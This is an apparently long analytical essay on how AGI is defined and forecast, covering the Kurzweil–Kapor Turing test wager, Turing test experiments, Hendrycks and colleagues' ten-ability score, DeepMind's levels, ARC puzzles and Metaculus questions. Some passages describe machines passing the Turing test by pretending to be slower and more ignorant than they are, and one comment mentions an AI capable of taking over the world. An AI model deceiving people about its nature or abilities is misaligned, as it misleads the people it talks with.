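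In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor argued that people have bodies, senses and emotions, and that these shape what they can think and talk about. He wrote that most of what people know about such experience is tacit, so nobody has put it in a book for a computer to read. He concluded that a computer without human experiences "cannot fool a smart judge bent on exposing it". Kurzweil expected researchers, working at an accelerating pace, to reverse-engineer the brain and build programs that worked the same way. According to Kapor, Kurzweil also expected computers to acquire knowledge from scanned books.

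Neither man's reasoning has held up completely. Language models came from training on text rather than from brain scans, so Kurzweil was wrong about the main route but partly right about reading. Results from short conversations count against Kapor's claim about tacit knowledge. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies, probably because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. But the experiment is weak evidence about the smart and determined judge Kapor had in mind, because most of its judges made small talk.

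Neither side appears to have conceded by October 2026, and a five-minute pass does not meet the rules. Kurzweil may call for a session before 2029 if he provides or raises the money for it. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he rejected Eugene Goostman's supposed pass and expected a long period of dubious announcements.

Forecasters favoured Kurzweil. At the end of October 2025, Barnett's Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) stood at 85%, with 525 forecasters. In July 2025, a play-money market, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, put his chances of winning at 60%. That market pays out only on an announcement from the Long Now Foundation, so bettors must also consider whether anyone will organise 24 hours of interviews in time.

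### Two hours with expert judges

The wager's rules do not require the judges to know anything about AI. A harder version does. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) asks for the date of the first test that meets these conditions:

- *Long*: the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours.
- *Informed*: every judge and every human competitor has expert knowledge of current AI systems and how they fail.
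- *Adversarial*: the judges do their best to unmask the AI, and the human competitors do their best to show that they are human.

The pass mark is low. At least half of the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human competitors. With five competitors, each of those judges would have to rate the AI above only one of them. The test is hard because the judges and the human competitors are experts. Judges can target known weaknesses, and competitors can deliberately do what current models do badly.

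In mid-October 2025, 175 forecasters gave a median date of 10 May 2029. A quarter of the probability lay before November 2026 and another quarter after October 2033. The median had been 10 March 2029 that August, according to Metaculus.

Comparing this forecast with the one for the wager shows how much the wording can matter. A median of May 2029 implies a little more than a 50% chance of a pass before 2030. Forecasters on the same platform, answering in the same month, gave the wager's test an 85% chance. Both tests last two hours, but only one requires expert judges and competitors. Three times as many people answered the wager question, so some of the gap may come from who took part.

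Play-money traders have predicted later dates, and their forecasts have moved more. Manifold's *AGI When?* defines AGI as passing a high-quality Turing test, either the wager's or a similar one. Its forecast was 2046 in May 2026, after readings of 2036 and 2038 that March. No obvious setback for AI explains a shift of eight years or more in about two months, so the change reflects the market more than AI progress.

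### What a longer conversation adds

Suppose that any single question has a 2% chance of exposing a certain machine, and that each question is independent of the others. The chance that the machine survives *n* questions is then 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times:

- after 8 questions, 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85, so the machine survives 85% of the time;
- after 200 questions, 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02, so it survives about 2% of the time.

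A quick typist could ask about eight questions in five minutes or, at one every 36 seconds, 200 in two hours. The same machine would usually pass the short test but almost never the long one, so even a forecaster who knew everything about the machine would need to know the test's length to predict the result.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose instead that half of all judges know a weakness of the machine and have a 4% chance of exposing it with each question, while the other half have no chance. The average is still 2%. The machine survives 8 questions 86% of the time, almost the same as before, so short tests could not distinguish it from the first machine. But it now survives 200 questions half the time, because extra time doesn't help judges who never ask the right kind of question.

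Other departures from independence make a long test harder for the machine. Judges can follow up on a suspicious answer, and a long conversation gives the machine more statements of its own to contradict. But people also give strange answers. If a person has a 1% chance of sounding like a machine on each question, a judge who acts on the first odd reply would wrongly reject that person 87% of the time over 200 questions. A sensible judge therefore compares the candidates over the whole conversation.

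Jones and Bergen also tested an intermediate length, repeating their experiment with 205 Prolific participants and games that always lasted 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona, and judges took it for the human 59% of the time. LLaMa reached 56% and ELIZA 17%. LLaMa and ELIZA each scored about ten percentage points lower than they had with Prolific participants in the five-minute games, but each drop could be due to chance.

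Tripling the time to 15 minutes did not help the judges much. It would have made little difference to the invented machine either. A median conversation in the longer games had 22 messages, about 11 of them from the judge, compared with about four from the judge in the short games. With a 2% chance of failing at each question, the machine's chance of surviving a game would fall only from 92% to 80%, which would be hard to detect in about 150 games per model. The 15-minute result rules out a machine that fails after the first few exchanges, but it is weak evidence about whether a machine would fail in the second hour.

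Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit, and 36 of their 37 judges identified the machine, GPT-4-Turbo. Their games averaged about 14 minutes, and they argue that a five-minute limit discourages judges from probing further. But duration did not predict whether a judge was right. The judges stopped when they were satisfied, so a short game may only mean that the machine was obvious. The model was also older than GPT-4.5, and the researchers had told it to answer in formal language, almost the opposite of the persona that worked in San Diego. The persona changed GPT-4.5's results so much that the prompt could explain a good part of the difference.

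Jones and Bergen list three ideas for future work: tests of an hour or more, expert judges, and rewards for correct verdicts. Until someone runs such tests, the forecasts for 2029 rely on extrapolation from much easier tests.

### Whether passing shows intelligence

Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, sorts reactions to language models' Turing test results into three groups. Some people think the models passed and so show signs of intelligence, some think they passed but are not intelligent, and some think they have not passed. The first two groups disagree about what a pass would prove, while the third is arguing about the rules of the test.

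The best-known argument that passing a Turing test proves nothing comes from the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation that could fit into the time limit and storing them all in a machine. After each message from the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and sends the next line. The machine would pass, although it only looks up replies and the programmers did all the thinking. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on what the answers are.

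An obvious reply is that nobody could build it. If the judge could type any of 1,000 sensible messages at each turn, eight turns would allow 10²⁴ different conversations and 200 turns would allow 10⁶⁰⁰, but the observable universe contains only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real machine that passes a two-hour test must produce its answers by some more compact method.

Block could accept this, because his argument is about the meaning of "intelligence", and an imaginary counterexample is enough for that. Turing had put his own question in terms of "imaginable computers", so the counterexample is fair to him. But the reply is a good one for a forecaster, who wants to know what she could infer from a pass by a machine that somebody has built. She could infer that the machine isn't a giant table. She could not rule out less extreme shortcuts, and a five-minute chat leaves far more room for them than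 a two-hour one.

A more practical objection is that people are easy to fool. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, Marcus applies his complaint about the ELIZA effect to GPT-4.5's result, and points out that ELIZA beat ChatGPT when ChatGPT wasn't given a persona. GPT-4o lost to ELIZA by two percentage points, which is too small a gap to mean anything, but it still damages the test that a much newer model did no better than ELIZA.

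Jones and Bergen accept part of this, but their transcripts suggest a different mistake. Many of the judges who chose ELIZA as the human did so because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. They were relying on their expectations of modern chatbots rather than seeing a mind in ELIZA. A machine also can't beat a real person merely by seeming plausible, since the judge compares the two directly.

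Using better judges would answer the objection more fully, but it is unclear who would judge better. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently made the participants more accurate. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum reported exposing the machine on the experiment's website in two questions, by asking how many words were in the sentence he had just typed. The machine answered eight and did not change its answer, while the human correctly answered nine. This was a single game against an unidentified model, and later models may count better, but an informed judge would ask this kind of question, and hardly anyone in the experiment did.

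A machine can also fail a Turing test by being too capable. If it multiplies large numbers instantly or knows the capital of every country, it reveals that it isn't human, so it has to pretend to be slower and more ignorant than it is. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models won by making mistakes as a person would. Some commenters on Manifold's market object that an honest AI would never pass. If a developer trains its models to say truthfully that they are AIs, they will fail the test.

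Turing replied that the handicap does not matter if the machine wins anyway, but this defends only the inference that a machine that passes is intelligent. It does not help with forecasts, because machines may have the ability long before one passes. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a set of forecasts, said that experts in the adversarial test might still find ways to recognise an AI long after it had transformed the economy or become capable of taking over the world. Conversely, the commenter added, an AI might pass and have little economic effect because of regulation or high running costs.

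Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how human a machine seems, or more exactly how well it fits the judges' expectations of people and of AI. Those expectations have changed since 1950, when arithmetic and chess looked like good ways to detect a machine. Today a witness who is bad at them seems more human. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from a Cambridge AI centre, describes a recent article in *Science* arguing that researchers should stop asking whether an AI can imitate, match or replace a human.

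### How the Turing test ranks models

In February 2025, a month before judges in a Turing test picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked real people, OpenAI published test scores that show the model's weakness outside conversation. The scores appeared beside those of o3-mini, a small model that, like o1, reasons at length before answering. On a hard mathematics competition for school students, GPT-4.5 solved 37% of the problems and o3-mini solved 87%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in software, GPT-4.5 scored 38% and o3-mini scored 61%.

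Two tests of programming also rank the models in opposite orders. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, GPT-4.5 scored 33% and o3-mini 11%, while o3-mini scored higher on the other test.

The Turing test can also rank much less capable systems level with or above better ones. ELIZA, which cannot do arithmetic, finished level with GPT-4o. GPT-5 was stronger than GPT-4.5 on most other tests, yet with the same persona it won 59% of its games with Prolific participants, while GPT-4.5 won 76%, though GPT-5's games were three times as long. GPT-4.5's win rate rose from 36% to 73% when the researchers told it to be shy and use slang. A forecaster who equated AGI with passing the five-minute test would have to say that GPT-4.5 was AGI only when it had those instructions.

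## Scoring a system across ten cognitive abilities

Under a capability-based definition, telling GPT-4.5 to be shy and use slang should not bring it closer to AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition of this kind. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make them possible. Under their definition, an AGI must match or exceed a well-educated adult in versatility (the range of things it can do) and proficiency (how well it does them). The paper turns this definition into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% is AGI.

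### Where the ten abilities come from

Psychologists have spent more than a century giving people mental tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people do well. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after three of them, arranges the results in layers. General intelligence is at the top. Below it are broad abilities, such as working memory, and each of these covers several narrow ones, such as repeating a string of digits. Almost all major intelligence tests now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

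Hendrycks and colleagues start from human abilities because people are the only known example of general intelligence. Kevin McGrew, a co-author, had earlier listed 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the group left out six physical or sensory ones and built its ten from the rest. A machine therefore doesn't need a body or a sense of touch or smell, but it does have to move a virtual mouse.

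*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for naming a precise comparison group and drawing on a century of test design. The paper also points out that psychologists developed the theory without AI in mind, but Hendrycks's group chose the weights and adapted the tests to judge machines, so those choices need their own defence.

The theory describes how abilities vary among people, and they may not vary the same way among machines. A person who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others, so good reasoning is some evidence of a good memory, but in a machine it may be no evidence at all. Hendrycks and colleagues say this is why they weight the ten abilities equally. They give no extra weight to reasoning about unfamiliar problems, which predicts a person's other scores, because they do not assume that it predicts a machine's.

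### How the scoring works

Each ability is worth ten points, which the researchers divide among narrower skills. They published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
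| Mathematics | Solve algebra problems from school competitions | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind an unfamiliar pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a story read days earlier | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
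| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech over background noise | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Say which of two numbers is larger, as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give some pass marks, rather than setting a fixed exam. Anyone can test a system with the best tests available at the time and publish a score. This makes it harder for a developer to raise a score by training on the exam questions, and the researchers also tell testers to rephrase questions to guard against this. But graders have to use judgement, so two careful graders could reach different totals.

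Some pass marks are exam grades, and others are percentiles of human performance. For science, a system can earn both points with top marks in two subjects on the Advanced Placement exams, which American school students take for university credit. For induction, the researchers use two private sets of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver completes a pattern. A system earns nothing below the 50th percentile of people, one point from the 50th and two from the 90th, with separate points for puzzles in words and in pictures.

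Some of the scoring is all-or-nothing. The two points for visual reasoning require proficiency at every skill on a list that includes reading charts and mentally rotating and folding shapes. GPT-5 got zero, but it could still have a good deal of partial ability.

A system also earns no extra credit for being far better than a person. GPT-5 already had the full ten points for mathematics in 2025. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists a 97.6% result that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, but Astra could still earn only ten points for mathematics. This ceiling suits a definition of human-level ability, but it means that spectacular results in one field may not change the score.

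A score of 100% is harder to reach than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents someone who has mastered all the tested dimensions, rather than someone with a college degree, so many graduates would score below 100%.

In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Those models date from 2023 and 2025, so their scores are of little use for judging newer ones. When the paper came out in October 2025, the researchers thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

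### Abilities that a chat can hide

A language model can reread the whole conversation before each reply, which can make its memory seem excellent during a chat. Hendrycks and colleagues count this rereading as working memory. To test long-term storage, they start a new session, switch off external tools and often wait for "48 hours' worth of experiences", meaning as much other activity as would fill two days.

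Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero for long-term storage. In one task for this ability, the tester introduces several fictional people and later asks which one is the botanist. In another, the system reads a 3,000-word story and later answers questions about its characters and plot. It might also have to learn an invented cipher by name and use it days later.

No Turing test run or proposed so far, even the two-hour ones, would reliably reveal this weakness, because each takes place in a single conversation. A judge would have to come back another day and ask what they had talked about. Someone using a companion like the one in *Her* would notice the problem by the second day. GPT-5 won most of its games in San Diego despite having no measurable ability in this area.

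The scoring rules forbid external tools such as internet search but do not specify whether the notes that many chat products save about their users count as external tools. Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of such workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". They argue that feeding a model ever longer records is expensive, can overload its attention and fails on work that builds on weeks of experience. They suggest instead a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it learns. For simple uses, such as remembering an address, users may not care which method the assistant uses.

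Made-up facts can also be hard to notice in conversation. A fluent answer about Napoleon's campaign in South Africa, where he never fought, sounds much like one about Waterloo. Four points depend on avoiding such inventions, and GPT-5 earned none of them. To pass, a system must have an error rate below 5% on a set of factual questions without internet access.

The score leaves out most of what makes a good companion. It gives no points for warmth, humour, persuasiveness or passing as a person, so a system could score 100% and still be unpleasant to talk to. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that social skills are spread across the other abilities. Two points are for theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person knows or believes, three are for a voice that sounds natural and converses without long delays, and one is for remembering a user's preferences. A system that failed all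 of these but earned every other point would score 94%.

### One number from ten

An average can also conceal a serious weakness. Suppose a system scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth. There are several ways to combine the results:

- The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by ten: (9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90%.
- The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root. Since one score is zero, the product is zero and so is the mean.
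- The minimum is the lowest score, which is also 0%.

The arithmetic mean lets a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another. That works for a budget but not for a car, where excellent seats can't make up for missing brakes. Hendrycks and colleagues use the mean but concede that it could mislead, giving the example of a system that scores 90% with no long-term storage. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power, but this comparison supports using the minimum more than the mean.

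Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. His formula raises each score *s* to a power *p*, averages the results and then reverses the power:

AGIₚ = (average of *s*ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average. Low scores count for more as *p* falls. The formula gives the geometric mean at *p* = 0 and approaches the lowest score as *p* goes towards minus infinity. Fourati calculates the result for values of *p* from −1 to 1 and averages them. By this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. He started from 58% for GPT-5, one point above the current published figure. The invented system with nine perfect scores would get just under 40%.

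When *p* is zero or less, a single score of zero makes the whole result zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. He reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, but that figure depends on the number chosen. A number a thousand times smaller would give 8%, and keeping the zero would give 0%.

The geometric mean can also exaggerate small improvements. If GPT-5 had earned one point for long-term storage, its ordinary average would have risen from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean would have jumped from 0% to about 49%. Neither average describes the change well, whereas the profile of ten scores shows which ability improved and by how much.

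Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, on which versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%. His measure gives GPT-5 24%, which is closer to those scores than the model's ordinary average is. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different quantities, and there is no reason they should match.

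Other researchers use different weights or thresholds. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability, so a system with no sensorimotor ability would score 50% even if it had full marks on everything else. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores each family of abilities by its worst result and awards a level only if every family meets that level's threshold.

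A system with full marks on all ten abilities scores 100% under every average above, so the choice of average affects how close a machine appears to be to 100% but not when it gets there. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. A straight line through their ordinary averages reaches 100% in early 2029, while a line through Fourati's figures reaches it in 2036. The minimum was zero for both models, so it gives no date. Two models are far too few for a serious forecast, but the seven-year gap comes from the averaging method rather than any disagreement about what the models can do.

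### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

Researchers at Google DeepMind had earlier proposed several grades of AGI instead of a single threshold. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, rate performance separately from generality. The performance levels, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) set them out, are:

| Level | Standard of performance |
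|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

A general system has to meet the standard on most cognitive tasks, while a narrow one has to meet it only in its own field. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is therefore a "Virtuoso Narrow AI". Like Hendrycks's group, Morris and colleagues judge what a system achieves, not how it does so.

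The word "most" means a system can have some gaps and still meet this standard. Suppose a system matches the median skilled adult at everything except storing new memories. It would fall short of AGI under Hendrycks's definition, but it could be a "Competent AGI" if tasks that require storing new memories are a small part of the list. Whether they are depends on who writes the list and how finely they divide the tasks.

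According to *Defining AI Agents*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the scheme has only two categories of generality. A system that can write essays and compose music is broader than AlphaGo but may be far from general. They propose five degrees, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from capability, so a highly capable AGI might do nothing until a person asks it a question. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", which would exclude such a system. This difference matters for forecasts because a company can keep a person in charge of every step a capable system takes, for safety or legal reasons, or because customers prefer it.

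In March 2026, a Google DeepMind group that included Morris and Shane Legg proposed a more detailed way to measure progress. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, and executive functions include planning and resisting a tempting wrong response.

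Some of these faculties overlap with Hendrycks's ten, but the two lists differ in ways that matter for a companion. The DeepMind list includes social cognition as a separate faculty, which covers responding appropriately in social situations. It doesn't count speed as a faculty, though Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure it separately because it depends on hardware as well as thinking.

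Burnell and colleagues also test whole systems, including any built-in tools, because users never interact with the model alone. A chatbot with a built-in notebook would therefore get credit for memory. They admit that better surrounding software makes the same model look more intelligent, as a calculator would make a person look better at arithmetic.

Their comparison group is a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. These people would take the same tests as the machine under the same conditions, and the machine's result on each faculty would be the percentage of people it outscored. This answers one of their criticisms, that earlier proposals, including Hendrycks's, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

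Burnell and colleagues report the ten results as a profile rather than adding them together. They treat a score below the human median on even one faculty as a significant weakness. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would beat the median on all ten. People who do well on one faculty tend to do well on others, so the true share is higher, but most people would still score below the median on at least one.

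The paper profiles only hypothetical systems. Good private tests do not yet exist for several faculties, including learning, attention and social cognition. Google launched a public competition to create evaluations for the framework, announced in the blog post *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026). Until such tests exist, forecasters cannot use the framework to date any AI milestone.

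### Intelligence as efficient learning

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet proposed an alternative to scoring existing skills. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. Suppose two people play a card game equally well, but one learned it in an afternoon and the other practised for ten years. They would get the same score on a test of skill, but the first would score higher on Chollet's measure.

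Chollet designed the original ARC puzzles to apply this idea. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require very little knowledge beyond simple ideas such as counting, shape and symmetry. Because the rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, memorising old answers should not help much. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of the same kind. In the newest version, ARC-AGI-3, the system explores unfamiliar interactive environments without written instructions and must discover the goal for itself.

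Hendrycks and colleagues include this kind of ability but give it little weight. They relate the ARC tests to induction, worth four points, and adaptation, worth one, so the ability Chollet treats as intelligence itself makes up about 5% of their score. A model could lose all five points and still reach 95%, though Chollet might regard it as having a great many skills and very little intelligence.

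A system might also fail in the opposite way, learning puzzle rules quickly but being unable to hold a conversation or remember its user. A high score on a particular test also may not show that a system meets Chollet's definition, because a developer can train a model on thousands of similar puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. AGI Society reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, cautions against taking even a saturated test as proof of AGI.

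### Three verdicts on GPT-5

GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but it is useful for comparing the approaches because its scores on both Hendrycks's ten cognitive abilities and an ARC test are published.

| Approach | Evidence about GPT-5 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks's ten abilities | 57% overall and zero for long-term storage | Not AGI |
| Levels of AGI | More capable than systems already at Level 1 | At least "Emerging AGI" |
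| Chollet's learning efficiency | About 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2 | Not AGI |

The middle verdict is an inference. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* puts language models from around 2024 at Level 1, and GPT-5 is stronger than those. Whether it reaches Level 2 depends on which cognitive tasks are on the list and how the median skilled adult performs on them. Someone who thinks mainly of writing, mathematics and factual questions would probably put it at Level 2, but someone who includes learning a job over several months would not.

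People who accept the levels can still disagree about which one counts as AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the term for Level 2, median human ability on most cognitive tasks. But Morris and colleagues call even their first level "Emerging AGI", and a company could truthfully quote that label. If Level 1 counts, AGI had arrived by 2023, when ChatGPT was already at that level. By Hendrycks's definition, it had still not arrived in 2025, when GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics but could not retain a short story for two days.

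## The Metaculus question on weakly general AI

Since January 2020, forecasters on Metaculus have predicted when a single AI system will complete a list of tasks much shorter than the list from Hendrycks's group. In August 2025, the median date in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2027. Developers released much stronger models over the next eleven months, yet the median moved later, to August 2028. By October 2026 it had moved back to September 2027. To interpret these dates, a reader has to know what the tasks are and how anyone would show that a system had completed them.

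### Four tasks for a single system

The question was originally about "Artificial General Intelligence", and Metaculus later changed the name to "weakly general AI". In the original wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, the author explains that AGI is hard to define precisely and that he wanted a definition tied to established benchmarks. He chose four tasks that he thought a typical college-educated person could easily complete:

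1. Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award in a contest for chatbots.
2. Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense.
3. Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages.
4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

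A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers can interpret only if they know something about the world. In "The ladder wouldn't fit in the van because it was too long", "it" means the ladder. If "short" replaces "long", "it" means the van.

One system must do all four tasks. The author did not want a collection of specialised programs, so the system should be able to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while playing the game.

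The question resolves if someone demonstrates such a system, or if its developers confidently and credibly state that it could meet the criteria. In a dispute, the question's author, listed on the site only as Anthony, votes with two AI experts he chooses. The resolution date is when the public first learned of the system and its capabilities, even if the judges accept it much later.

### Which tasks models have completed

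In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote that models had completed three of the four tasks. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, which left only the Atari game. The site cautioned that independent confirmation varied by task.

The SAT claim is probably the safest. Blockchain.News adds that OpenAI's documentation put GPT-4's scores near or above the required mark. The question originally also required that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. A trader commenting on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* doubted that any developer would exclude SAT questions "just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria". Metaculus has since dropped this condition, which better models alone could not have met.

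The Winograd claim is plausible for recent models but less certain for GPT-3. The criterion requires a robust set of schemas, such as WinoGrande, so a high score on the original challenge might not be enough. None of the Manifold traders who named an obstacle chose this task.

GPT-4.5's Turing test result falls well short of the Loebner standard. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 post by someone following the Metaculus question, describes the contest's 2018 finals. Four judges questioned four chatbots and four people over four rounds. In each round, a judge had 25 minutes with one chatbot and one person, so every chatbot faced 100 minutes of questioning. A chatbot needed to fool half the judges to win silver. Mitsuku, which won bronze that year, did not come close.

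Metaculus's administrators have interpreted the criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because Loebner judges had asked the chatbots Winograd schema questions. Jones and Bergen's judges were ordinary participants who talked with GPT-4.5 for only five minutes.

According to the post, this is the hardest of the four tasks because it is the only one in which someone tries to make the system fail. A judge who finds a weak point can keep asking about it. The contest's preliminary round was much easier, with 20 fixed questions and no follow-ups, and the post says a suitably trained GPT-4 could probably have passed as human in that round.

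Luck also matters with only four judges. A perfect imitation of a person would fool each judge half the time, so it would fool at least two of the four in only 69% of contests. A machine that fooled each judge only 30% of the time would still win silver in 35% of contests. The word "reliably" in the criterion may be meant to exclude such wins, but the author didn't say how many passes would be enough.

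### Twenty-four rooms

*Montezuma's Revenge* is a 1984 video game in which the player explores underground chambers, collecting keys and avoiding enemies. It is notoriously difficult for programs that learn by trial and error. These programs start by pressing buttons more or less at random, then repeat whatever earned points, but in this game a player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any.

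Researchers still use small parts of the game as a challenge. In *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the program had to complete only the first room, where it earned 100 points for fetching the key and 300 for opening the door. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that under most methods that reward curiosity, the program never scores. The paper's new method made some progress within 20 million steps. If each step lasted four frames, as is common in this research, that is about 370 hours of play at the console's 60 frames per second, nearly four times the limit.

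Specialised programs can do much better with enough practice. Superinteressante's *Inteligência artificial aprende a jogar 57 jogos de Atari melhor que humanos* reports that DeepMind's Agent57 outscored a typical player on all 57 games in a standard Atari set, including this one. But it could play only one game at a time, and it could not take the SAT or hold a conversation.

A general model has an advantage over these programs because it has already learned that keys open doors. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra completed the puzzle game *Portal* without human help, as described in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. An enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had set up the game to pause while the model computed its next move. The software also gave Astra the player's position along with screenshots, whereas the Metaculus question allows only visual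 inputs. The run suggests that the Atari task may be within reach, but it doesn't show that any model has completed it.

The wording leaves some doubt about what a model would have to do. A language model may have read descriptions of all 24 rooms during training, and it is unclear whether following them would count as learning the game. It is also unclear whether the 100 hours of play include time when the game is paused.

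Another problem with Mollick's tally is that it combines the achievements of three models. A single current model might well be able to do what all three did, but the question requires someone to show that, or the model's developers to vouch for it.

### A stricter question and a different history

The forecast moved much earlier before it moved later. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the median forecast was 2050 in early 2020, when there were about 20 forecasters. The median was October 2042 about a year before the article, and January 2026 by the time of the article in 2023, when there were 747 forecasters.

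Metaculus also asks when the "first general AI system" will arrive. A copy of that question on a play-money market, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, sets out four harder tasks for a single system:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can exchange images and audio as well as text;
- control a robot that assembles a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions;
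- average at least 90% on a large set of questions from many academic fields, with at least 75% in every field;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

Metaculus later dropped the 75% minimum, and the wording in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* does not include it. The robot requirement is the largest difference between the two questions, since the weaker one involves no physical work.

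The table gives both medians. The third column shows how far away the weakly general system was when forecasters made the prediction.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | Months away | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 | – |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 | February 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 25 | October 2032 |
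| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 | 8 November 2030 |

Between October 2025 and July 2026, the weaker question's median moved later by ten months, while the stricter question's moved earlier by eight. Longterm Wiki recorded the stricter median as September 2032 in March 2026, so it stayed in 2032 and 2033 throughout. It had previously been earlier. *Forecasting AGI*, an analysis of several forecasts, reports a 50% chance on Metaculus of AGI before mid-2030.

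### Why the date moved later

The passage of time could account for the whole delay. In August 2025, forecasters put a quarter of their probability before 9 January 2026, half before 19 April 2027 and three quarters before 5 June 2030. If they learned only that no system had qualified in the next eleven months, they would have to discard the probability they had put on dates before late July 2026, about 36% if it was spread evenly between those points. The new median would split the remaining 64% in half, at about July 2029.

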